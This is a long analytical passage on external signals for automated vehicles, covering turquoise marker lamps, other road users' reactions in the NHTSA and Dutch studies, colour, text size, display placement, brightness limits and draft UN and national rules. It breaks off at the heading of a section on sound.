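The largest test in real traffic comes from NHTSA. *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 highway trips in Maryland in 2019, in an area where nobody was testing automated vehicles. The test car, a Cadillac, looked ordinary on some trips and on others had a roof pod, large "self-driving" lettering and an illuminated rear sign that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF".

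A researcher in the back seat watched 3,758 drivers pass in the next lane and counted those who looked at the car for more than two seconds. Sensors detected tailgating (following less than one second behind for at least 20 seconds) and cut-ins that left a gap of less than 0.6 seconds. The percentages below combine the trips in each condition.

| Behaviour of other drivers | Ordinary car | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
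|---|---|---|---|
| Long glance while passing | 2.9% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Moved a lane further away while passing | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Tailgated, among those following | 11.1% | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| Cut in closely, among those entering the lane | 11.8% | 12.7% | 14.2% |

The study did not establish that drivers exploited the marked car. The differences in tailgating and cut-ins between the marked and the ordinary car were not statistically significant. More drivers moved away from the marked car, and those who stayed in the next lane took longer to pass it, roughly 5.5 to 6 seconds on average compared with about 4.5. However, the sample was too small to rule out exploitation. The cut-in figures are compatible with no effect, but also with an increase of about five percentage points.

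Jenness and colleagues found significantly less tailgating when the sign was "ON" than when it was "OFF", and take this as evidence that drivers responded to the sign's meaning as well as to the car's strange appearance. They may be right, but the amount of tailgating behind the ordinary car fell between the two, and this was one of many comparisons. The result does not establish that a lit marker lamp keeps other drivers at a distance.

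The clearest effect was distraction. Ten times as many drivers took a long look at the marked car, and people in 28 passing vehicles appeared to photograph it. Long glances away from the road ahead are associated with a higher risk of crashing, so this counts against conspicuous marking. But drivers stared almost as often when the sign read "OFF", which suggests that the lettering and roof pod drew more attention than the fact that the car was driving itself. A small lamp might attract fewer looks, and drivers would presumably lose interest once such cars became common. The observer knew which version of the car she was in, which could have influenced her glance counts but not the sensor data.

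Smaller studies give the fear of exploitation more support. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) had 18 men drive their own cars on a quiet Dutch road and meet a Toyota Prius. The same professional always drove the Prius in the same way, but on some runs it had a fake sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker. To show the smallest gap he would accept, each participant watched the Prius approach at 40 km/h and lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it. Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the marked car and pulled back in closer to it after overtaking. They followed it at about the same distance as they followed the unmarked car.

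Part-way through, the researchers told some participants that the self-driving car avoided risks and could predict what others would do. The average gap this group accepted fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. Another group read that the car could not always detect its surroundings, and their average hardly changed (6.7 and 6.5 seconds). At 40 km/h, a car 7.6 seconds away is about 84 metres off, so the smaller gaps were not dangerous in themselves, and nobody pulled out. But the experiment shows how a reputation for caution could lead drivers to accept smaller gaps, and a lamp would show them which cars are driving themselves.

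Other results fit this explanation. Soni and colleagues describe a field test with ten drivers in China. Drivers who believed in automated vehicles followed them more closely than they followed ordinary cars, sceptics stayed further back, and neutral drivers made no distinction. In a German simulator study by Trende and colleagues, 17 drivers were more likely to accept a gap at a junction in front of an automated car when they were under time pressure. *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* describes a similar simulation in which the automated cars were all bright yellow with nobody inside, a far more obvious cue than a lamp. In a pilot study by the British transport laboratory TRL, a few participants felt more confident about pulling out in front of an automated vehicle, but most judged the gap as they would with any other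 car.

Pedestrians have so far tended to be more cautious than Millard-Ball's argument predicts. *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger* cites studies in which people were less likely to cross in front of an automated vehicle when they recognised it as one. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) reports a field observation in which many pedestrians did not recognise an automated vehicle, and takes this as support for a marker lamp. But it also reports that people crossing in a group mostly did not look at the traffic once somebody else was on the crosswalk, and those people would not have seen a lamp.

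In the game of chicken, *p* is whatever the pedestrian believes it to be. A pedestrian who sees the lamp has a reason to wait if she thinks automated cars are unreliable, and a reason to go if she has often watched them stop. Experiments with people who have never encountered such a car are therefore weak evidence of how pedestrians will behave after years of living with them. People who are cautious now could still exploit the cars later.

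On this evidence, the main argument for a status lamp is that it would help the police and others who manage traffic. The lamp has not made vehicles easier to predict in experiments so far, and a data record serves accountability better. Other road users could plausibly exploit a vehicle they know is driving itself, but the harm found so far is too small to justify forbidding the lamp.

### A Level 2 car that looks automated

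The Cadillac in Maryland was a Level 2 car, and the driver used its Super Cruise system on half the trips. On the other trips she kept her hands high on the wheel where others could see them, even when the sign behind her read "Automation ON". With the sign on, about 30% of passing drivers took a long look at the car when her hands were visible, compared with 32% when they were out of sight. The counts give no evidence that drivers noticed the contradiction between the sign and her visible hands.

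Whether such a car should have a marker lamp depends on the lamp's purpose. If the lamp is meant to help others predict what the car will do, there is an argument for fitting one, because software is choosing the speed and lane position. It would mislead the police, which is Smith's objection to turquoise lights on such cars. If the purpose is transparency, the message "driving itself" fairly describes what a bystander sees but not what the law requires.

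A shared lamp has to follow one of these answers, and the police's answer is the safest. Leaving the lamp off Level 2 cars deprives other drivers of some information, but in the experiments that information hardly changed how they drove. With a lamp on these cars, an officer may wave on a driver who should be watching the road but has stopped paying attention. China's draft ban on the lamps below Level 3 and the American rule that no occupant may be expected to watch the road both avoid this danger.

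### A Level 3 car that hands back control

A Level 3 car poses a different problem, because whether it should show that it is driving itself changes during the trip. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when it reaches the limit of the conditions it was designed for and gives the person at the wheel ten seconds to take over. In that time the car covers almost 140 metres, with the automated system still driving but the person putting down her phone, looking up and reaching for the wheel.

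The lamp could go out when the car makes the request or when she takes control. Switching it off at the request would suit the police, because she should no longer be watching a film by then. But for up to ten seconds, it would wrongly indicate to everyone else that a human was driving. Switching it off when she takes over would be accurate for people nearby, but an officer might then see a lit lamp while the driver is ignoring the car's request. An investigator would need the time of both events, which a lamp can't record.

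The change from automated to human driving matters most if it happens in the middle of a manoeuvre. For example, a car may have begun to turn across a cycle path, with the automated system slowing for a cyclist it has detected. The person in the driver's seat then grabs the wheel early, without checking the mirror. The lamp correctly goes out, but the cyclist has to notice this, work out that a human is now driving and guess whether that person has seen her.

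The September submission to the UN task force would make the change even harder to see. It calls for a steady light, so the lamp could not blink to signal a handover. It would also allow the lamp to be off on the side where the indicator is flashing, and if the lamp is already dark there, the cyclist might see no change at all. Manufacturers could protect her better through how the car drives than through its lamps. The system could complete a turn before asking the driver to take over, and keep braking for the cyclist if the driver takes the wheel too soon.

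## Colour, light patterns, text and symbols

All three drafts make the marker lamp blue-green, largely because the other obvious colours already mean something in traffic. Red lamps mark the back of a vehicle and brighten when it brakes. Amber is for indicators and hazards, and white is for headlamps and reversing. A green traffic light means go, and in many countries blue lights are for the police and other emergency services. The Drive's *Get Ready for a New Color in Traffic* describes turquoise as possibly the first colour added to this set in decades.

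A coloured light on a vehicle usually gives information about the vehicle, whereas a traffic light is an instruction to the viewer. A red brake lamp means that the car ahead is slowing, and a red traffic light means that the driver facing it must stop. People rarely confuse the two because one is on a car and the other is on a pole. A coloured light on the front of a car, aimed at pedestrians, could be either kind of signal.

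### Why turquoise

Werner (2019), in *New Colours for Autonomous Driving*, compared four candidate colours for identifying automated vehicles: the turquoise Daimler had proposed, selective yellow (the deep yellow of some fog lamps), mint green, and purple or magenta. The criteria included how sensitive the eye is to each colour, how it looks to people with colour-vision deficiencies, how attractive it is and how likely it is to be unique on the road. Turquoise did better than the other three on most criteria.

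The eye responds most strongly to green light by day and to blue-green light in the dark, so a turquoise lamp looks brighter than a purple one of the same power. Mint green is close to traffic-light green, and selective yellow is close to amber.

The argument for turquoise based on colour blindness depends on the shade. To people with the most severe red-green colour blindness, a narrow range of blue-greens looks white or grey, so they could mistake a lamp in that range for an ordinary white one.

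A regulation has to define a light's colour more precisely than by name. Engineers plot it on a chart with two coordinates, *x* and *y*, which together describe hue and vividness but not brightness. Standard daylight, known as D65, lies near the middle, at about *x* = 0.31 and *y* = 0.33, and colours become more vivid towards the edge. A chromaticity boundary encloses one area of this chart, and a lamp complies if its light falls inside. SAE's J578 sets these boundaries for the existing signal colours.

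A standard has to define turquoise narrowly enough to exclude green, blue and white. Werner recommended adjusting Daimler's turquoise to make it easier to tell from daylight. The limit on the green side is also tight, because many traffic lights use a slightly bluish green that colour-blind drivers can distinguish from red more easily.

In *Color and Animation Preferences for a Light Band eHMI*, Dey, Habibovic and colleagues (2020) asked 400 people online about a light band, shown in five colours and three animations, on a car that was giving way. They concluded that cyan is a neutral colour for this message. A neutral colour suits a lamp that shows only whether a person or the automated system is driving, since nobody should cross or wait because of it. But if a cyan light is supposed to mean "I am stopping", people have to learn that meaning.

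In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues classed 563 papers as mainly about external interfaces. Only 16 of these (3%) studied colour as a topic in its own right. That is little evidence for a colour that three sets of rules may soon specify, although a lamp that only has to be distinctive needs less evidence than one that people have to understand at first sight.

### What green means on a car

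A green light on an approaching car could mean "I am going" or "you may go", and a pedestrian who chooses the wrong meaning may step in front of it. Red is also ambiguous. A red front brake light would mean that the car is slowing, but a pedestrian who reads it like a traffic light would stay on the kerb.

*Survey on eHMI concepts* (Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter, 2019) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with a light strip that was steady green while the car waited and showed fast-moving red while it drove. The colours were meant to work like a pedestrian signal, but participants associated green with a moving car and red with a stopped one.

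*Which of 729 Colors Is Best for Signaling 'Please (Do not) Cross'?* (2020), a later study by the same three researchers, tested colours across the whole range a screen can show. They put a coloured panel on the bumper in a photograph of a car and asked people online to rate how intuitive each colour was, from 0 to 100. One experiment, with 1,444 usable participants, asked about "please cross", and another, with 1,326, asked about "please do NOT cross". The table gives median ratings.

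| Colour of the panel | "Please cross" | "Please do NOT cross" |
|---|---|---|
| Close to pure green | About 90 | Mostly 20–30, but up to 60 for some greens |
| Close to pure red | Below 20 | Up to 89 |
| Pure cyan | 55 | 39 |
| White | 43 | 26.5 |

Participants clearly favoured green for "please cross". But they disagreed widely about red and green, and some found green intuitive for "do not cross", which makes sense if the colour refers to the car rather than the pedestrian. The researchers recommend using green to invite people to cross and avoiding both red and green when telling them to wait.

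If a standard requires signals to describe what the car is doing rather than tell people what to do, it should probably avoid green. Pedestrians would read a green light beside the word "STOPPING" as permission to cross, not just as a statement about the car.

Cyan was not perfectly neutral, as it suited "please cross" somewhat better than "do not cross". Some participants in the survey by Dey and colleagues thought it was close to green. In another online study, a greener shade called aquamarine encouraged people to cross about as much as green did. A marker lamp stays lit whether or not the car is going to stop, so people who mistake its colour for green could step in front of a car that is not giving way.

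These studies cannot show how far the boundary should be from green, because participants saw the colours on their own screens, which differ, and none saw them on a lamp in daylight. The 61 participants whom the researchers classed as colour-blind gave similar ratings to everyone else, though their ratings for red and green were less extreme.

Context can also resolve the ambiguity. The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) cites an experiment by Zhanguzhinova and colleagues in which red and green lights that changed as the car moved or stopped led to smooth crossings and more trust. People can learn a consistent code, but on the street every manufacturer would have to use the same one.

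### Steady, pulsing and sweeping lights

A light can also signal by changing over time. Participants in the survey by Dey and colleagues preferred a band that flashed or pulsed as a whole to any pattern that moved sideways. A uniform pattern also has the advantage of looking the same from both kerbs. A light that sweeps from left to right, as BMW and others have proposed, moves in the same direction as a pedestrian crossing from one side but in the opposite direction to a pedestrian crossing from the other.

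Designers have given the same light patterns opposite meanings. The light strip in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* swept inwards when the car was yielding. In a design by Lagström and Lundgren, which the 2019 survey describes, the strip contracted when the car was starting to move and expanded when it was yielding. Ford's test car flashed a bar of white light four times before setting off again, while Faas and Baumann used a slowly flashing blue-green lamp for yielding.

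| Pattern | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Steady cyan | "I am driving myself" | "I am not going to stop" |
| Light moving inwards | "I am giving way" | "I am about to move" |
| Flashing | "I am giving way" | "I am about to move" |

The two meanings of steady cyan are the most troubling, because the drafts would make the light familiar. *A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a steady cyan band for a car that will keep driving. For a car that is yielding, the band brightens and dims 48 times a minute, just below the slowest rate that the rules allow for an indicator. If the public learned from marker lamps that steady turquoise means only that the car is driving itself, a pedestrian would have no reason to read the same light as a warning that the car will not stop.

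One solution is to use colour for one message and movement for another, as in the robotaxi display from *Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios*. The display turned purple for the waiting passenger and stayed white if the car was not picking anyone up. In principle, turquoise could show who is driving and a pulse could show that the car is giving way. However, the September submission to the UN group proposes a steady light for the marker lamp, which would rule out a pulse. A signal for "I am stopping" would then need a separate lamp or a different form.

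People have to learn any abstract light pattern. An ordinary indicator hints at its meaning by flashing on the side the car will turn towards, but nothing about a pulsing band suggests stopping. Learning can be quick. Participants in De Clercq's experiment understood an ambiguous moving light after a few trials, and Lagström and Lundgren's strip needed only a short period of training. Bazilinskyy and colleagues still want a standard signal to make sense without training, because people under stress tend to fall back on their first habits.

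In their 2019 survey, they asked 1,466 people to interpret 28 pictures, videos and patent drawings of 22 industry concepts. Light-based designs were among the least clear at first sight, and many respondents mistook displays without words for sensors. A pedestrian who makes that mistake on the street may conclude that the car has detected her, though the light was not meant to show that.

Lights were the subject of 163 of the 563 papers in the 2026 review, more than any other type of interface. Only 25 papers examined light patterns themselves, and researchers have compared ways of animating light bands far less often than they have built the bands.

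### Words, icons, eyes and projections

Words were the clearest form in the 2019 survey. The highest-rated entry was a video of a car that showed "go ahead" on its bumper and whose headlamps turned into animated eyes. The words probably mattered more than the eyes, because a video of another car with eyes and coloured lights but no words came twelfth, and a still picture of it came nineteenth. The comparison was not well controlled, since each company presented its own design in its own way.

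A second survey, of 1,319 people, varied the words and colours on the same photograph of an approaching car. When the car displayed "WALK" in green, 86% said they would feel safe to cross, compared with 64% when the word was red. Only 25% said they would feel safe with a blank green panel, and 20% with a blank red one. One respondent asked, "For whom is red?" Colour strengthened a message people could already read but conveyed very little by itself.

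Text depends on a shared language. Respondents from English-speaking countries found the English messages clearer than other respondents did, although both groups rated text above the alternatives. All respondents could read and type, so the result does not apply to small children, adults who cannot read or tourists who do not know the local script.

Icons avoid some of these problems, but they have to be familiar. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite research in which people understood symbols on traffic signs better than words and could read them from further away, but also studies in which first-time users were slower and made more mistakes with icons. A walking figure on a car is ambiguous in the same way as a green light, because it means "walk" on a pedestrian signal, but Waymo uses it to tell drivers behind the car that somebody is crossing.

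Animated eyes combine two messages that should be separate. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), eyes looking at the pedestrian meant both that the car had noticed her and that it was safe to cross, although the first does not guarantee the second. According to *eHMI* (2021), a review of external vehicle interfaces, the smile on a concept car by the Swedish company Semcon also confirms two things, that the car has detected the pedestrian and that it has decided to stop. If the smile did not appear, a pedestrian would not know whether the car had failed to detect her or had detected her but not decided to stop.

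A zebra crossing projected onto the road was the clearest of the designs without words. Although UN Regulation 149 allows only white projected symbols, the shape is so familiar that its colour hardly matters. But a white projected crossing looks much like a painted one, and a painted one may give pedestrians a legal right of way.

Sunlight can also make projections invisible. If a car projects a crossing using 2,000 lumens, roughly the output of a pair of headlamps, onto white stripes with a total area of 5 square metres, it adds 400 lux to the stripes. Direct sunlight on the road is about 100,000 lux, so the stripes would be only 0.4% brighter than the gaps between them, and people need a difference of around 1% to see them even in good conditions. On a dull winter day of 2,800 lux the difference would be 14%, and at night the crossing would be obvious. Pedestrians used to seeing it at night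 might wonder why it was missing at noon.

| Form | Share of the 563 papers | Understood without learning? | Language and literacy | Distance and daylight | Legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps and light bands | 29% | Rarely | No reading | Visible from far away | Restricted colours; extra lamps usually steady |
| Text | 27%, together with other displays | Mostly | Reader must know the language | Needs large letters | China's draft bans it on lamps |
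| Icons | Mostly counted with displays | If already familiar | No reading, but meanings vary between cultures | Readable at a smaller size than text | Unfamiliar symbols may count as confusing in the US |
| Eyes and faces | 8% | Partly | No reading | Small movements are hard to see from far away | China's draft bans expressive faces |
| Projections | 7% | A zebra crossing, yes | No reading for symbols | Washed out by sunlight | White symbols only under UN rules |

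### How large the letters have to be

Only six of the 563 papers examined how legibility depends on distance and size, although the basic calculation is simple. An object looks smaller from further away because it takes up a smaller angle in the viewer's field of vision. For letters of height *h*, seen from a distance *d*, the angle *θ* is given by

*h* = *d* × tan *θ*.

Small angles are measured in arcminutes, which are sixtieths of a degree. A letter of 5 arcminutes is about the smallest that a person with normal eyesight can read on an optician's chart. An ergonomic standard for electronic displays asks for at least 16 arcminutes, and 20 to 22 for comfortable reading. At 50 metres:

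- 5 arcminutes requires letters of 50 × 0.00145 = 0.073 metres, or about 7 cm.
- 20 arcminutes requires letters of 50 × 0.00582 = 0.29 metres, or about 29 cm.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds. If the letters on the car are 7 cm high, a pedestrian cannot read them comfortably until it is 12.5 metres away, which leaves her 0.9 seconds before it reaches her if it does not slow down.

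Width is a bigger obstacle than height. If each letter is 70% as wide as it is tall and the gaps are a tenth of the height, "WALK" in 29 cm letters is about 90 cm wide. Designers would like to avoid that instruction, but "STOPPING", the safest message to show, is about 1.8 metres wide, roughly the width of a car. *How Much Space Is Required?* (Rettenmaier et al., 2020) measured the fronts of 18 car models and found that the narrowest radiator grille was 77 cm wide.

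The display standard's letter height of 20 arcminutes may be too demanding for a car, because at 88 metres it would require letters 51 cm high. Rettenmaier and colleagues asked 30 people to read a random group of four letters on an LED panel from that distance. When the letters were 14 cm high, 28 people read them correctly, compared with 20 people at 11 cm and four at 8 cm. The researchers recommend 17 to 20 cm for that distance, or about 7 to 8 arcminutes.

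That recommendation is probably too low for the general public. The participants were mostly young, and their eyesight averaged almost one and a half times the usual standard for normal vision. Scaling the letters up to suit normal vision gives 10 to 11 arcminutes, or 14 to 17 cm at 50 metres. The participants could also take as long as they liked, and the tests took place on dry winter days, without summer sunshine on the panel.

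Symbols were easier to make out than letters at small sizes. At 8 cm, 16 people could tell which way an arrow pointed, four times as many as could read the letters. But they knew to expect an arrow and only had to work out its direction, whereas a pedestrian who sees an unfamiliar icon must first recognise what it is.

Partly legible text can be worse than none, because someone who makes out only the second half of "DON'T WALK" gets the opposite message. "WILL STOP" and "WON'T STOP" differ by just a few letters. Even on a computer screen, between 17% and 20% of respondents in the second 2019 survey said they would feel safe to cross in front of a car showing "DON'T WALK" or "WON'T STOP". If a standard allows words, opposite messages should look different even from too far away to read.

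Text size is mainly a problem for oncoming drivers and on fast roads. At 10 metres, letters 6 cm high meet the 20-arcminute standard, and "STOPPING" would be less than 40 cm wide. A car therefore has room for words in the slow, close encounters where a new signal would be most useful, but choosing which language to use is harder.

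## Where the display sits and how bright it is

Designers have proposed displays in at least six places, each of which some road users cannot see. A cyclist beside a car, for example, cannot see a word on its grille, even if the word is large enough to read at 10 metres.

| Position | Who can see it | Who may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Grille or bumper | Pedestrians and drivers in front, including children and wheelchair users | Anyone beside or behind the car, or looking over a parked one |
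| Windscreen | People in front, many of whom already look there for a driver | Anyone beside or behind; a small child close to a high bonnet |
| Roof | People in front, even over parked cars; people all round if the display is on a dome | People standing close to a tall vehicle |
| Sides | Cyclists alongside, and pedestrians at a corner the car is coming round | People directly ahead or behind |
| Rear | Following drivers, and cyclists catching up with the car | Anyone in front |
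| Road surface | People near the projected image, even if they can't see the car | Most people in bright daylight |

Dey and colleagues found in their survey that most concepts assume one pedestrian crossing in front of one automated vehicle. Designers have therefore concentrated on the front.

### The front, the sides or the road

Eisma, van Bergen and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Display Location on Crossing Intentions and Eye Movements*, compared displays on the roof, windscreen and grille, above the wheels, and projected onto the road. They showed 61 people 36 animated clips from the viewpoint of a pedestrian waiting to cross. The clips repeated six traffic scenes with each display position and with no display. When a car was going to stop, "Waiting" and a walking figure appeared 1.2 seconds before it began to slow. A car that was not going to stop showed "Driving". Participants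 held down the space bar whenever they felt it was safe to cross, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

Displays on the roof, windscreen and grille did best. As the car approached and slowed down, participants held the bar down for longer with these than with the other two displays, which still did better than no display. The wheel display did relatively well when a car came round a corner, because the other displays on the car were then out of view. Eisma and colleagues conclude that a vehicle should show its message on several sides.

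The students who ran the experiment noted in their own report, van Bergen, ter Brake and colleagues' *Eye-tracking for identification of effective External Human Machine interfaces*, that participants soon learned where the display was in each clip and looked there before it lit up. This was easy because every car in a clip had its display in the same place. If one manufacturer used the roof and another the grille, a pedestrian would have to search each car for its display. The roof, windscreen and grille performed about equally well, so it probably matters more that manufacturers agree on one of them than which one they choose.

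The participants were all engineering students aged 19 to 27, and they watched the clips on a monitor, without sunlight or rain. The displays also gave them less of an advantage at a T-junction than on a simpler straight road.

The projection did poorly because participants looked back and forth between the image on the road and the car. Suppose a car is 15 metres up the road from a pedestrian, in a lane whose centre is 3 metres from her, and projects a message 5 metres ahead of itself. She sees the message and the windscreen about 9 degrees apart, but the eye sees sharply across only about 2 degrees, so she can't read the message and watch the car at the same time. The angle widens as the car gets closer. The image on the road also looks flatter to a child or a wheelchair user, whose eyes are lower, and is harder for them to read.

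A side display too draws a pedestrian's eyes away from the front of the car, if she has learned to look for it there. It is also hard to read from ahead. To a pedestrian on the kerb, 16 metres in front of the display and 2 metres to the side, a message on it appears only about an eighth of its real width. A side display therefore suits a plain light better than words.

Newer Korean results are more favourable to projections. GlobalAutoRegs' *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026) summarises a government-funded project in which projected messages shortened pedestrians' crossing decisions by 3.64 seconds. In the project's surveys, 77.7% of responses to a combination of projection and display were positive. The summary leaves out what the projections were compared with, so the time saved is not evidence that a projection works better than a display on the car. With the combination,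 though, a pedestrian who watches the car can still read the message.

Limits on brightness are another obstacle. *An Efficient Projector Concept to Meet the Challenge of Signal Road Projection at Daytime* (Hornung, 2025) estimates that a projected symbol needs 150 lux to be clearly visible at twilight, 3,000 lux under an overcast sky and 10,000 lux in direct sunlight. Proposed rules for projected signals would limit a projector to 12,000 candelas. At that limit, a lamp 80 cm above the road could provide 3,000 lux up to 1.2 metres away, but 10,000 lux only up to about half a metre away.

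Hornung, who works for the lamp maker odelo, designed his projector to project a turn signal onto the road right beside the car, where these distances are just about enough. If the same limit applied to a zebra crossing projected 5 metres in front of the car, the road there would receive at most about 74 lux, half of what he thinks a symbol needs at twilight.

### Viewing angles

Lighting rules set a lamp's angles of geometric visibility, the range of directions from which people must be able to see it. Under UN Regulation 48, a front or rear direction indicator must be visible from 80 degrees towards the outside of the vehicle to 45 degrees towards the inside, measured from straight ahead or straight behind. The vertical range is normally 15 degrees above and below the horizontal. Nothing on the vehicle may block the view of the lamp within these angles.

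Japan's National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory (NTSEL) wrote the September 2026 submission to the UN task force. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the submission proposes turquoise marker lamps at the front and rear, with optional ones at the sides, and the same viewing angles as for direction indicators.

Without the side lamps, this arrangement would leave a stretch beside the car where no lamp is visible. Suppose a stationary car 4.5 metres long has a marker lamp at each corner that meets only the minimum angles, and a cyclist overtakes it, riding 1 metre from its side. She loses sight of the rear lamp shortly before she draws level with it and cannot see the front one until she has just passed it, so she sees neither for almost 5 metres.

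A lamp on the wing mirror could fill much of the gap. *ADS Marker Lamps – Results of Field Testing and Customer Studies* (Betz, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) describes Mercedes test cars with marker lamps in the headlamps, mirrors and tail lamps, close to the indicators.

At the UN in 2025, experts from France and Japan supported visibility from all directions. The case for it is strongest for a status lamp, because a police officer may approach a car from any side and the lamp means the same thing from each side. A signal for "I am stopping" matters mainly to people in front and alongside, because drivers behind can already see the brake lamps. If side lamps were optional, their absence would be ambiguous, as it is with any other optional marker lamp.

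### The Japanese observation experiments

NTSEL has also tested how marker lamps look to people. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, a list of UN documents, includes NTSEL's August 2025 report to the task force on an outdoor observation experiment. Two conference abstracts from that October appear to describe the same work: Abe, Kato and colleagues' *Outdoor Evaluation Experiment Under Daytime and Nighttime Conditions* and its sequel.

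In the first experiment, the researchers mounted a long blue-green lamp on the front edge of a car's roof and varied its intensity and the speed and pattern of its pulsing. Ordinary drivers judged how visible it was by day and at night. In the second, the researchers put small lamps near the headlamps and asked about visibility, annoyance and glare. They switched on the direction indicators in both experiments to see how the lamps looked together, and in the second they also switched on the dipped headlamps.

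The abstracts describe the method but not the results, though the same team has published results from a darkroom experiment. In *Effects of Luminous Intensity and Modulation on Nighttime Perception* (Abe, Kato and colleagues, 2025), 20 people looked at a horizontal blue-green lamp above a pair of headlamps, set up to look like a roof lamp about 20 metres away at night. The team was interested in pulsing because Japan does not forbid blue-green lamps on ordinary cars, and a pulse might distinguish a genuine marker lamp from a decorative one.

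High intensity and fast pulsing both made the marker lamp more annoying and more dazzling, and participants found it less visible. Both also made the direction indicator harder to perceive. This last result matters most because the indicator, unlike the marker lamp, shows where the car is about to go.

NTSEL later proposed a steady lamp, dimmed only at night, which fits these findings. A darkroom test with twenty people cannot show how bright the lamp should be in sunshine, so the outdoor tests were necessary.

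### Bright enough by day, dim enough at night

A lamp that is easy to see at noon may dazzle people at midnight. The light that reaches an observer's eye, called illuminance and measured in lux, depends on the lamp's intensity *I* in candelas and its distance *d* in metres:

*E* = *I* / *d*²

The draft that GTB circulated in June 2026 would allow a front marker lamp of 50 to 300 candelas by day. At 50 metres, a lamp at the upper limit gives 300 / 2,500 = 0.12 lux, and one at the lower limit gives 0.02 lux. The table also includes the draft's night-time limits and a distance of 5 metres, which is typical for a car waiting at a crossing.

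| Front marker lamp | At 50 m | At 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 300 cd (daytime maximum) | 0.12 lux | 12 lux |
| 125 cd (night-time maximum) | 0.05 lux | 5 lux |
| 50 cd (daytime minimum) | 0.02 lux | 2 lux |
| 10 cd (night-time minimum) | 0.004 lux | 0.4 lux |

At a tenth of the distance, the illuminance is a hundred times higher. Hornung gives 9.5 lux as a typical level under street lamps, so a marker lamp left at its daytime maximum would shine more light into the eyes of a pedestrian 5 metres away than the street lamps cast on the road. At its night-time minimum, the marker lamp would give the pedestrian about as much light as the moon does.

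The day and night ranges overlap, so a manufacturer could comply with the June figures without dimming. A front lamp fixed at 100 candelas would satisfy both ranges, and so would a rear lamp fixed at 30, but each would be towards the faint end of its range by day and the bright end at night. Dimming is better if it works, and a light sensor should control it rather than a clock, since a car can drive into a tunnel at noon.

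Whether someone notices a lamp by day depends on how well it stands out from its surroundings, as well as on illuminance. A strip 1 metre long and 3 cm high with an intensity of 300 candelas has a surface brightness (luminance) of 10,000 candelas per square metre. White paintwork in direct sunlight reaches roughly 23,000, so the strip would look dimmer than the paintwork around it. A square lamp 5 cm across with the same intensity would have a luminance of 120,000, which is easy to see at noon but unpleasant at night. A dark surround would help a long strip stand out without increasing its luminance.

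Sunlight can also weaken a lamp's colour. *The Evolution of Surface Light Guides in Automotive Signal-Lighting* (Kreipe and Studeny, 2025) explains that in modern lamps with clear covers and white reflectors, some sunlight reflects back out and shifts the coloured light towards white. The paper mainly discusses red tail lamps, but the same thing would happen to turquoise, where the shift matters more because some colour-blind people already confuse certain blue-greens with white. If a standard required colour tests only in a dark laboratory, they would not detect this shift.

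The blue in the light may make glare worse at night. Driving Vision News' *Glare Forum Report* (2025) cites American findings that 1,000 candelas from an LED headlamp feel like 1,600 from a halogen lamp, which emits less blue. European researchers found only a small difference on a scale of discomfort. Both results concern white headlamps, so they don't show how bright a turquoise lamp should be. But they and the Chinese complaints about dazzling blue lights are reasons to test glare with the actual colour.

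The UN task force has also discussed whether marker lamps could replace front position lamps or daytime running lamps, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN rules require at least 400 candelas from a daytime running lamp, more than the June draft would allow from a marker lamp. Unless the limits change, a car with marker lamps instead of daytime running lamps would be harder to notice by day.

### Trucks, buses and roof lamps

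A lamp is usually brightest straight ahead, so its best height depends on whose eyes are level with it. On an ordinary car, a roof lamp is about 1.5 metres above the road, close to the eye level of a standing adult. A lamp beside the headlamps, at about 70 cm, is well below that level but much closer to the eye level of a child or a wheelchair user. A glare test that uses only standing adults would underestimate how uncomfortable low lamps are for people whose eyes are lower.

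On a truck, by contrast, a roof lamp may be too high for people close in front to see. It is visible over a line of cars, which helps a police officer looking for it from a distance. But if the lamp is 3.8 metres up and only has to be visible down to 15 degrees below the horizontal, an adult must stand more than 8 metres in front of the truck to be within that range, and a child about 10 metres. On a bus with a lamp 3 metres up, the distances are about 5 and 7 metres. People closer than that might still see some light, but the rules would not guarantee it. In the Munich experiment, the car stopped only 4 metres from the pedestrian. A roof lamp on a truck or bus would need a much wider downward angle, or a second lamp lower down.

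The stretch in which a cyclist can see neither the front nor the rear lamp grows with the vehicle's length, and is more than 12 metres beside a 12-metre bus. The case for compulsory side lamps is therefore much stronger for buses and trucks than for cars. The task force discussed truck side lamps in September, but the draft still left open how to specify side lamps and whether to allow roof mounting. UNECE's *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026) shows that the task force had also discussed both issues in March.

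On an articulated truck, the trailer hides the back of the tractor unit. The UN draft covers trailers, and NTSEL would apply the rules to those towed by automated vehicles. The trailer would then need its own rear marker lamp and a connection to the automated system in the tractor. Operators often swap trailers, and existing trailers have neither the lamp nor the connection. If an automated tractor pulled an existing trailer, a police officer following the truck would have to overtake it to find out whether it was driving itself.

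## Sound

A blind pedestrian cannot see a marker lamp, and would miss every signal from a vehicle that used only light. Tran and colleagues find that research is converging on simple visual cues. Sound could help her, as well as people who are looking the other way or standing behind a parked van.

A vehicle can use sound for four purposes. A hum shows that the vehicle is present, and a horn warns of danger. A voice or a chime could signal an intention, such as "I'm stopping", and a melody can help a passenger find her car. Passers-by can ignore the melody but not the horn, so the sounds have to be easy to tell apart.

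### What the rules for quiet vehicles cover

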